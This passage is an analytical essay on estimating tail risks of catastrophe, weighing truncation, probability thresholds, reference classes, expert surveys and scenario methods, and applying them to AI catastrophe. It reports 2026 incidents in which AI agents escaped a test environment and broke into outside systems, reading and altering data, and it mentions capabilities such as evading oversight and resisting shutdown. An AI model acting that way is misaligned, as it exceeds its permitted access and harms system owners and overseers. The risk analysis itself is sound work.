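Millner examined a policy that stabilises carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level, using a conservative damage estimate from Nordhaus. If f and gamma are both 2, the policy is strict enough in his model only when eta is below 1.5, so it would not be strict enough with eta at 2. Because the model sets no minimum level of consumption, this condition shows which way a fat tail pushes policy but not how strict policy should be.

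Money spent on preventing one catastrophe also can't be spent on preventing others. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one. Preventing all of them would cost 120% of GDP, so the amount worth spending on each has to fall. Dethier adds that an analyst who gives climate change a fat tail because its worst outcomes are uncertain should do the same for nuclear war and other dangers. He suggests that the tail may need to be much fatter for more speculative dangers, such as an AI that turns on humanity. Giving only one danger a fat tail would exaggerate the benefits of policies against it.

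### Which possibilities to count

Dethier thinks that economists have misunderstood their own dispute. Weitzman and Nordhaus both accept that nobody can say how improbable the collapse of civilisation is. They disagree about whether an analysis should include a possibility whose probability is unknown. Weitzman includes it because the evidence does not exclude it. Nordhaus, in his earlier work, leaves it out and expects governments to adjust their policies as they learn more.

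Dethier sees this as a disagreement about method that more data or better theorems are unlikely to settle. Practical and ethical reasons count too. For example, if both approaches led to the same policies, economists would have good reason to use the simpler one, even if it described the uncertainty less faithfully. Dethier therefore wants economists to build models that treat all catastrophes alike and then compare the policies that follow.

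His diagnosis fits their general statements better than some of their specific arguments. Nordhaus's limit of 12 °C is a claim about the climate that evidence could refute. If physicists established a firm limit on warming and economists agreed on the harm at that limit, much of the dispute would disappear. Until then, an analyst has to decide how to treat outcomes that she can neither rule out nor assign a reliable probability.

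### Ignoring small probabilities

An analyst may leave an outcome out of a decision because she believes it cannot happen, as Nordhaus believes of a climate sensitivity far above 12 °C. Or she may leave it out because she thinks it is possible but too improbable to take into account. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a decision rule of the second kind in 2019.

Truncating the tail makes a claim about the world, and it needs evidence that outcomes beyond the cut-off are impossible. A decision-maker can instead give those outcomes a small probability and ignore them while it stays below a threshold. This is a policy for making decisions, so no event can prove it false. If an improbable disaster happens anyway, it is still consistent with the probability she gave it. New evidence can also raise that probability above her threshold, which it cannot do if the probability is zero.

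An example that Nordhaus uses against unlimited utility shows the appeal of a rule that ignores tiny probabilities. Suppose the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the money is worth spending even if the probability of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. The rule avoids this conclusion, but so does a floor under consumption. With a lambda of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 10 billion, Weitzman's utility function makes protection worth about a ten-millionth of annual consumption, or $10 million if the world consumes $100 trillion a year. Only someone who thinks the harm has no limit, or a limit so high that tiny probabilities still dominate, needs the rule.

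She then has to choose a threshold, and small differences in probability near it can have large effects. Suppose she ignores anything below 1 in 10,000 and lambda is 10,000. She would give up half of all consumption to prevent a catastrophe just above the threshold, but nothing to prevent one just below it. Weitzman calls such thresholds arbitrary and cites the legal scholar Matthew Adler, who argued against them in detail in 2007. They are also hard to apply when estimates are poor. Published estimates of the annual probability of extinction through war range from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 16 trillion, and almost any threshold she might choose falls within that range.

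A second difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. In the invented example with an alpha of 0.5, one war in 283 kills more than 80 million people. If she splits those wars into 1,000 equally likely ranges of deaths, each range has a probability of 1 in 283,000. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, she would ignore every range, although their combined probability is still 1 in 283.

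She can avoid this by applying the threshold to exceedance probabilities, so that she ignores a death toll only if the chance of one at least that high is below the threshold. This is equivalent to truncating the distribution at a chosen exceedance probability. A threshold of 1% puts the cut-off at 10 million deaths. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% raises the cut-off to a billion and makes the mean ten times as high.

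An analyst who uses exceedance probabilities must still decide how to group people, years and causes. The owner of one high-hazard dam could ignore a risk that would cause more than one failure a year across all such dams in the United States. A danger with an annual probability of 1 in 15,000 is below the threshold in any one year but has about a 1 in 150 chance of occurring within a century. Twelve independent dangers of that size have about an 8% chance of producing at least one catastrophe in that century. An analyst who adds the dangers up over a century would therefore consider all twelve, even though each is small enough to ignore in any one year.

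## Whether the lack of precedent bounds AI catastrophe

No AI system has ever killed people on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Someone who wants to give such a catastrophe a probability of zero, or very close to it, could argue from three premises:

1. AI has caused no event with mass deaths.
2. The record without such an event is long enough to be informative.
3. Outcomes far beyond anything on record deserve a negligible probability.

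The analyst who truncated war deaths at the worst war so far reasoned the same way, but she had a hundred wars to fit, while an analyst of AI has almost no data. The argument is right that AI has been harmless so far, at least on this scale. Its other two premises are much weaker, although sceptics have better reasons than these for expecting no catastrophe.

### What AI systems have done so far

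AI systems have killed a small number of people. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff went through the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms and malfunctions reported to have occurred since 1982. In about 2023, he counted at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and thought fewer than ten was the most reasonable figure.

In 2026, AI agents, which take actions such as running programs as well as answering questions, also began to make news by entering computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Another break-in became public in September. According to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises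 need to gain control of their own AI*, an OpenAI agent that was doing research had broken into a national health database in Australia. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) describes the target more narrowly as the reporting service for Australia's Medicare statistics, and adds that agents have obtained a research organisation's non-public data and altered a third party's database.

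In these incidents, the agents got into computers, read data and in at least one case changed it. None was a mass-casualty event. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

### A tail fitted to AI deaths

Freitas-Groff tried to fit distributions to the deaths in the database and extend them to 8 billion. The table gives the annual probabilities he obtained after leaving out the zeros in the data.

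| What he counted | Normal | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed directly | 0 | 0 | 1 in 43,000 |
| People killed directly or indirectly | 0 | 0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| People killed or repressed | 0 | 0 | 1 in 9,600 |

A normal or lognormal curve gives a probability of practically zero even without truncation, while a Pareto curve gives a risk of the same order as some estimates for war. None of the fits passed his statistical tests. He warns that the data are too sparse for any real extrapolation and gives this exercise very little weight.

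Data on more deaths from factory robots and self-driving cars would not help much in estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. These machines can kill only the people near them, so the number of victims in each accident has a low natural limit. A curve fitted to thousands of such accidents would describe that limit well, but it would not apply to an AI system that could act through the internet or help someone make a weapon.

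### A short record of changing systems

To get an upper bound from the absence of a catastrophe, the analyst has to decide when the record began. The table uses the exact form of the rule of three, in which the 95% upper bound on the annual probability after n years without a catastrophe is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Start of the record | Quiet years | Upper bound on the annual probability |
|---|---|---|
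| First incidents in the database, 1982 | 44 | 6.6% |
| Release of the chatbot ChatGPT, late 2022 | about 4 | 53% |
| Coding agents that work unattended, 2025 | about 2 | 78% |
| First system capable of escaping human control | 0 | 100% |

These are bounds rather than estimates, and hardly anyone thinks the annual probability is near 53%. But the record is too short to support a figure as low as one in a million, so anyone who gives that figure must have another reason for it.

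Counting uses instead of years doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people have used AI a trillion times without a mass death. The upper bound is then 3 in a trillion per use. If they use it another trillion times next year, the bound is compatible with an average of three catastrophes in that year. When a technology is spreading quickly, next year's use may exceed all the use so far, and the bound would then allow an average of more than three.

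Both calculations also assume stationarity, and the events of 2026 are evidence against that assumption. According to Recorded Future, OpenAI called the July attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". If that description is right, an analyst who in June had truncated the distribution of such attacks at the worst one so far would have been wrong within weeks.

Criminals' use of AI has changed too. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the weaknesses exploited were familiar, but AI let the attackers work faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

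Several commentators see the July attack as less of a break with the past than OpenAI does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that are almost bound to happen in complex, tightly connected systems. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, also treats the attack as predictable in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. Recorded Future blames poor governance, and ITPro says that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. If they are right, better controls could bring the number of incidents back down. The rate would still vary, so the average over past years would be a poor guide to the next year.

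Part of the apparent rise may also come from more thorough searches for incidents. ITPro mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches involving their agents. Some of these may be old, which would mean that more incidents happened earlier than were known at the time. Counts can also overstate AI's role. South Korea's financial regulator reported 40 hacking incidents in about five weeks of autumn 2026, but Eurasia Review points out that this was the total for the sector, and that nobody had established that AI was involved in each one.

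No one can calculate from these incidents whether, or by how much, a mass-death event has become more likely, because reading a statistics database is very far from killing millions of people. But the incidents make the years before 2026 less informative, because most systems in use then could not have carried out such attacks on their own.

### Borrowing a record from other catastrophes

When an event has no precedent, a forecaster can use a *reference class*, a set of past cases that seem similar enough to supply a base rate. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* builds one for disasters in general from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. It finds 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Only 17 of these (eight famines, five wars and four epidemics) lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1%.

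Because older records are patchy, Steinhardt calculates rates from 1500 onwards. Eleven of the 17 disasters have happened since then, or about one every 50 years. Above 1% of humanity, the frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, which is an alpha of 1. A disaster that kills 10% of humanity should therefore happen about once in 500 years, with a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. Steinhardt does not extend this pattern to 100%, but doing so would give an extinction about every 5,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with 200,000 years of human survival.

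No new technology has caused a catastrophe of this size by itself, and Steinhardt counts that as a reason to lower the probability for AI. But he also notes that some disasters are global or regional from the start, like a change in climate, while others spread because they copy themselves, like a virus, or involve coordinated groups of people, like an army. AI systems can copy themselves and could learn to coordinate, so he adds another 10% to the 25-year probability of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity. That figure is his personal judgement and doesn't follow from the 85 events, so a forecaster who disagrees with him about AI could accept all his historical data without adding anything to the probability.

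Freitas-Groff looks for classes that might include the arrival of AI more capable than people. The table shows what each class implies about the chance that such an AI causes human extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Deaths from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
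| Serious defects in products, such as cars and drugs | nearly 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species wiped out by a newly intelligent or invasive species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The means differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Depending on how he combines the classes, his probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of the world's resources that AI would control are higher, between 5% and 60%, so the answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe.

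The choices within a class matter almost as much. About 67% of large-animal genera disappeared after humans arrived, so the estimate is 67% if humans are the only newly intelligent species that counts. Freitas-Groff also considers all great apes, which belong to four genera. As far as he knows, the other three caused no extinctions, so he divides by four and gets 17%. Including all 72 primate genera lowers the estimate to 0.9%. A forecaster can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 72 by redefining intelligence, without new evidence about extinctions.

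Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what someone must believe to reach a high or low estimate. He gives the most weight to intelligent species, because many arguments about AI compare humanity's position with that of animals. A forecaster who thinks other species died out for reasons peculiar to biology, such as disease and hunting, would give this class less weight. Freitas-Groff's reply is a fair defence of starting from base rates, but the rates vary too widely across classes to provide a cut-off.

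### What a cut-off would have excluded in 1940

The history of explosions tests the remaining premise, which concerns outcomes far beyond the record. In December 1917 the *Mont-Blanc*, a French ship carrying nearly 3,000 tonnes of explosives, caught fire and blew up in Halifax harbour, Canada. This was the largest human-made explosion until 1945. The table compares it with the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima and the largest hydrogen bomb tested, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

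| Explosion | Year | Energy in kilotons | Multiple of Halifax | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax | 1917 | about 2.9 | 1 | about 1,800 |
| Hiroshima | 1945 | about 15 | 5 | about 70,000 to 140,000 by the end of 1945 |
| Tsar Bomba | 1961 | about 50,000 | 17,000 | none |

An analyst who truncated the distribution at the record in 1940 would have given zero probability to both later explosions. She would have done somewhat better with an untruncated Pareto tail. With an alpha of 0.5, an explosion that breaks the record has a 45% chance of being at least five times as large as the record and a 1 in 130 chance of being at least 17,000 times as large. With an alpha of 1, the chances are 20% and 1 in 17,000. But she would have estimated alpha from accidental chemical explosions, which have a different cause from nuclear ones.

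An explosives engineer could have suggested a better limit. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4 million joules, however large the bomb, so matching the Tsar Bomba would take 50 million tonnes. Nobody could have put that much in one place, though a few more ships like the *Mont-Blanc* could have carried enough explosives to match the Hiroshima bomb. The engineer's limit is still correct for chemical explosives, but it does not apply to uranium-235, which releases nearly 20 million times as much energy per kilogram if all of it undergoes fission.

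Physicists had grounds to know this by 1940. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin at the end of 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained how much energy each split released. In 1939, teams in Paris and New York found that fission also releases neutrons, which could split further atoms and start a chain reaction. All of this appeared in scientific journals. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in a secret memorandum that a bomb containing five kilograms of uranium-235 could equal several thousand tonnes of dynamite, about the size of the Halifax explosion or larger.

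Physicists in 1940 could not be certain that an atomic bomb would work. Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated how much uranium it would need, and Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could separate enough of the right isotope. As late as 1945, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off. A reasonable observer in 1940 might have given an atomic bomb only a modest probability, but even that estimate would have required reading about physics, because no study of past explosions would have suggested such a bomb.

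This example benefits from hindsight, because the bomb did work. The same project also produced a fear that proved unfounded. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would set off a fusion reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. Nobody had yet exploded a nuclear bomb, so physicists had no record to consult and instead calculated how quickly the reaction would gain and lose energy. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the losses would exceed the gains even under extreme assumptions. Their case for a near-zero probability was based on a physical mechanism, and it would have been just as strong if there had been no history of explosions at all.

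Such calculations can still leave something out. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, mainly because its designers had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the yield.

### The sceptics' case

A sceptic doesn't have to rely on AI's own short record. People have feared many inventions that caused no global catastrophe, and she can treat AI as one more. Freitas-Groff turns this argument into a number. He starts with a standard prior for an unknown probability, which is centred on one half, and updates it on n feared inventions that did not cause extinction. For the next such invention, this gives:

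P(extinction) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

The probability depends on which inventions seem threatening enough to include. It is 6.3% with about seven inventions and 0.6% with about 81. He thinks these figures are too high because they start from even odds and ignore everything else people know, such as how long humanity has survived. The sceptic can agree, but to reach one in a million by this method alone, she would need a list of about 500,000 feared inventions.

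She also has to consider why the feared catastrophes did not happen. Some were never possible, like the burning of the atmosphere. Others may have stayed unlikely because people took precautions. In 1974, for example, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they agreed on safety rules before most of the work resumed.

Her demand for a mechanism is harder to answer. By 1940, physicists could name the isotope, the reaction and the energy it would release. Nobody can do the equivalent for an AI that kills everyone. According to Axios, such an AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what it does, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI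 cannot build superintelligent AI. He was responding to Anthropic employees who warned in September 2026 that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years.

Without some limit on speculation, every imaginable disaster would have a claim on public money. Governments do not prepare for an alien invasion, and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody would believe them if they put the chance of one at 80%. They also object to multiplying a poorly supported probability by an enormous harm. This can make a remote possibility outweigh every other concern, as in Pascal's wager, where the threat of an eternity in hell makes belief in God rational however improbable God is.

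Probability theory puts some limits on speculation. Ten thousand mutually exclusive scenarios can have an average probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and every detail added to a story makes it less probable. Steinhardt, who is worried about AI, says that most stories about the future are far too specific to be likely. These are good reasons to give very little weight to any particular account of how AI would destroy humanity. They are weaker reasons to doubt that AI might cause a catastrophe by some route, which is the possibility a cut-off would rule out.

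The lack of a known mechanism is likewise a reason for a low probability, but a mechanism can exist before anyone has described it. In 1930 nobody could have explained how to build a fission bomb, because the neutron had not been discovered. A sceptic who relies on the lack of a mechanism should therefore be ready to raise her estimate as researchers learn more about what AI systems can do. This requires an initial estimate above zero, because under Bayes's theorem a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

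### When no reference class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these records can supply a probability, because extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event to have a reference class. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no class is perfect. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% with a different set of past accidents, which is tolerable. For AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can be used to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

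They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Physics and nuclear test data give an estimate of how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. The extrapolation is trustworthy because the same physical process produces small and large impacts. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, and no comparable theory exists for either.

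A forecaster's track record does not make up for the lack of precedent, because someone who consistently exaggerates tiny risks could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way to grade forecasts, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

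The same objections apply to a confident estimate of zero. The years since the invention of AI without a catastrophe are also a reference class, so if no reference class fits AI, this one doesn't either. No theory of AI rules out a catastrophe the way the 1946 calculation ruled out igniting the atmosphere. A forecaster who truncates the distribution is therefore making a numerical estimate with no better basis than an estimate of 10%.

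Suppose a third forecaster rounds every probability below 1% down to zero. In the same thought experiment, about one event in 20,000 would happen after she had called it impossible, and the logarithmic rule would give her an infinite penalty for it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this penalty as a reason to suspect that forecasters report the high end of their range. It is equally a reason to avoid forecasting zero, although nobody could apply the penalty after human extinction.

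Narayanan and Kapoor do not say the probability is zero. They list reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk, and in a footnote they set aside the reasons why forecasters may underestimate it. They justify this by arguing that governments would use high estimates to restrict people's freedom, so those who want restrictions must prove their case. That is a respectable principle for deciding when a state may coerce people, but it doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is. A government could follow it, decline to restrict AI, and still think the risk might be substantial.

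They want policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the essay replied that the risk could also be high, so policies should help in that case too. The reader also noted that the essay predicts, without apparent doubt, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If the probability of catastrophe is unknowable, it's hard to be confident about which policies would raise it.

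### Limits that evidence could test

Since the record cannot justify a cut-off, anyone who proposes one needs to show that there is a limit on what AI can do, what it can reach or how fast it can cause harm. Evidence could support or undermine a claim about any of these limits.

A limit on capability is the most direct bound. If today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, as the International AI Safety Report concluded, an analyst can give that outcome a very low probability for as long as people use only those systems, but she has to reconsider with each new model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already had, in part, at least one ability on the list in Axios, reaching real-world systems. Newport's claim about superintelligence, if true, would set a longer-lasting limit, but the companies could refute it by building a superintelligent system. It also would not cover every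 danger, because Axios describes another path to catastrophe in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that might not require superintelligence.

Limits on access depend on how well people enforce them. An AI cannot misuse a laboratory or power station it cannot reach, either directly or through someone it has deceived. Eurasia Review recommends that computer systems refuse unauthorised requests where the data are stored, so that protection does not depend on an investigator noticing an attack. Such defences do stop some attackers. In a campaign against universities in East Asia that Amazon reported in November 2026, some long attempts failed, though in another case the attackers found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI's models also got out of a test environment that was meant to limit their access.

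Narayanan and Kapoor make the case for a limit on speed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that AI will transform society over decades. Organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from a new technology. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation and testing slow adoption further. If harm spreads no faster than adoption, people will have time to notice problems and correct them.

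This argument covers harm from AI that people have chosen to adopt. Break-ins by AI do not depend on the victim reorganising, so they can happen much faster. In a case that Microsoft described in November 2026, an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed passwords and keys to extracting secrets from a cloud service. Eurasia Review stresses that this is a single case and not a typical speed. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also assumes that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, rather than while companies develop it. Yet the break-ins that Carlson lists happened during training or evaluation.

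The essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, and they have not tried to attach probabilities to it. Someone could accept all of it as the most likely future and still think there is a 5% chance of something much worse. The limit on speed would justify a cut-off only if it held in nearly every plausible future.

An analyst can include her doubts about such limits in the estimate. Suppose she is 95% sure that a limit on capability will hold for the next decade, and gives a catastrophe a 2% chance if it fails. Her estimate for the decade is then at least 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. If a catastrophe requires three limits to fail, each with a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000 if the failures are independent. They may not be, because a system that can get around one safeguard could probably get around others. If the limits always fail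 together, the chance is 5%. Testing the same model against several safeguards at once would give her some idea of which figure is closer.

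## How AI catastrophe is estimated without a fitted tail

Analysts have no record of AI catastrophes to fit, so they rely on forecasters' judgement, written scenarios, mathematical models of sudden change, and insurers' experience. Few name a size above which the probability is zero, but their estimates can still leave out the largest outcomes, for example because of the average they choose or an incomplete list of scenarios.

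### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions) for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the main results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

For one question, forecasters estimated the probability of a global catastrophe, which the survey defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate probabilities for a catastrophe directly caused by AI and one from any cause, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median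 expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert gives a catastrophe from any cause a 15% chance by 2100. The institute also divided each expert's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

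Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. This is an argument for a taper, because such rules would make very high death tolls less likely without ruling them out. The argument applies only to dangers that are preceded by a warning.

The survey also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

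Together, the answers to the two questions suggest how heavy a tail the experts have in mind. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 16 million times the other question's threshold of 50. If events occur independently, a 62% chance by 2050 corresponds to about 0.97 expected events, and a 5% chance to about 0.05. The expected number therefore falls only about 19-fold over that range of sizes, which for a Pareto tail would require an alpha of about 0.18. Using the 1% from the slow scenario instead of the 5% raises alpha to about 0.28. Either tail would be far heavier than the one Clauset fitted to wars between states, which has an alpha of 0.53.

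This comparison is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions and because financial damage alone can qualify as the smaller event. But it suggests that the experts are not extrapolating from smaller disasters. Their answers make more sense if they expect a catastrophe to have a different cause, which would make it a dragon king.

The answers also don't show how many people a catastrophe would kill beyond the first 10%. At a 5% probability, expected deaths are 40 million if the catastrophe kills exactly 10% of 8 billion people, and 400 million if it kills everyone.

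### What a median leaves out

The published probabilities are medians, and very different panels can have the same median. The table shows three invented panels of 100 experts.

| Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 say 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 80 say 1% and 20 say 30% | 1% | 6.8% |
| 51 say 0 and 49 say 20% | 0 | 9.8% |

In the second panel, the median would still be 1% if the 20 worried experts said 90% instead of 30%. In the third, reporting the median has the same effect as truncation. It gives the catastrophe zero probability because a bare majority thinks it impossible, even though almost half the panel puts it at 20%.

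A government that trusts all the experts equally and wants to calculate expected deaths should use the mean. But the mean can depend on very few people. With slow AI progress, the experts' median estimate for 2030 is 0.08%. In a panel of 100, one expert who answered 10% would add 0.1 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the median itself, and that expert might have misread the question. The critics of Grilo's war estimates faced a similar choice between median and mean, but they could compare his curves with recorded wars. No AI catastrophe has occurred that could be used to check the experts' estimates, so the full spread of answers is more informative than either the median or the mean.

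### Scenarios and underwriting

A forecaster can give a probability without explaining how the catastrophe would happen, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts should write the explanation first. It contrasts AI with new medicines, where doctors already know what liver damage is and only need to find out how often a drug causes it. Many harms that AI could cause have never happened, and nobody has thought of some of them.

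Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the groups would then repeat the process. The proposal is modeled on an exercise in the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The exercise specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so an insurer could work out which of its policies would be affected. Estimating the probability of such an attack is much harder, and the AI version would require probabilities as well as losses.

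To add up the losses, Carpenter and colleagues start with a *compound Poisson process*:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time, and each Z is the loss from one catastrophe. Catastrophes occur at random but at a constant average rate, and their losses are independent draws from a single distribution. The expected total loss is therefore the rate multiplied by the time and the average loss.

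In the simplest version, losses have an exponential distribution. Suppose a catastrophe happens once every 50 years on average and kills a million people on average. The expected toll is then 20,000 deaths a year, whatever the distribution. But with an exponential distribution, only 1 in 22,000 catastrophes kills more than 10 million people, while with a Pareto distribution that has the same mean and an alpha of 1.1, 1 in 176 does. The exponential puts the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 100 million at about 4 in 10^44, so it effectively cuts off the tail. Carpenter and colleagues use the exponential as an illustration before moving to a more general model, but any version needs a distribution of losses, and there are no data for choosing one.

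The list of scenarios also limits the tail. An event that nobody has written a scenario for adds nothing to the total, just as if it had been proved impossible. Each round of writing leaves fewer events unimagined, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that the resulting estimates are more complete and better calibrated than those based on history alone. They accept that the process cannot remove the ambiguity. Writing out a scenario can also lower an estimate, because an underwriter who reads the steps an attack would require may find one that would probably fail.

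An analyst could use a method that ecologists use to count animals to estimate how many scenarios are missing. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, a second team lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 30% of the first team's scenarios. If it also found 30% of all scenarios, there are about 100. The two lists contain 58 different scenarios, so about 42 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because teams that have read the same books will think of the same things. The method also doesn't show how probable or deadly the missing scenarios are, so the analyst still has to judge how much probability to reserve for them.

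*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts that covered cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and some forms of loss of control. The workshop suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover a fraction of possible scenarios. A lower bound can help a government compare two defences, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

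Jackson and colleagues also point out that most current models treat the steps of a scenario as independent. This can make a catastrophe look much too unlikely. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI system has a 50% chance of completing each one if it is highly capable and a 10% chance if it is not. If the two cases are equally likely, the average chance per step is 30%, and multiplying five of these averages gives 1 in 412. But the same system attempts all five steps, so the analyst should calculate the chance of completing all five in each case and then average the two results, which gives 1 in 64. Modelling these dependencies takes a lot of work, since ten parameters form 45 pairs.

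### Damage near a critical point

Another approach derives the tail from a theory of how AI systems fail. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how small changes in conditions can cause sudden changes in a system.

The model describes an AI system by a single number x, which could be its degree of misalignment. A control parameter c varies at random. As long as c is below a critical value c₀, the system stays near a safe state and does no damage. Above c₀, the safe state disappears and x jumps to a much larger value. The damage Y is proportional to x to the power p. Near the critical value, Perrier allows x to follow either of two power laws:

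x ∝ (c − c₀)^(−m) or x ∝ (c − c₀)^m

These lead to very different tails. With the first, x is largest when c is only just above c₀. For the damage to exceed some large y, c has to land in a narrow strip above the critical value, and the width of the strip is proportional to y^(−1/(mp)). If c is about equally likely to land anywhere near c₀, then:

P(Y > y) ∝ y^(−1/(mp))

This is a Pareto tail with an alpha of 1/(mp). If m is 1/2, alpha is 2 when damage is proportional to x (p = 1) and 1 when it is proportional to x squared (p = 2). Even a control parameter with a thin tail can therefore produce damage with an infinite mean. But the smallest overshoot does the most damage here, which is hard to imagine for a real AI system.

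With the second power law, a larger overshoot does more damage, and the tail of Y depends on the tail of c. If c has a Pareto tail with exponent a, the damage has a Pareto tail with exponent a/(mp). If c has a maximum, so does the damage. In this version, a heavy tail comes from the analyst's assumption about c, not from the critical point.

Perrier's theorem combines both versions. It requires the overshoot needed for damage y to shrink towards zero as y grows, which fits the first power law, but the formula that follows makes the overshoot grow, which fits the second. Taken literally, the first condition would make the damage infinite every time c crossed c₀. The worked example, which uses the potential x³ − cx, contains neither the safe state nor the jump. A system settles at a local minimum of its potential, but this potential has none when c is below the critical value of zero, and above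 zero the minimum moves away from x = 0 gradually.

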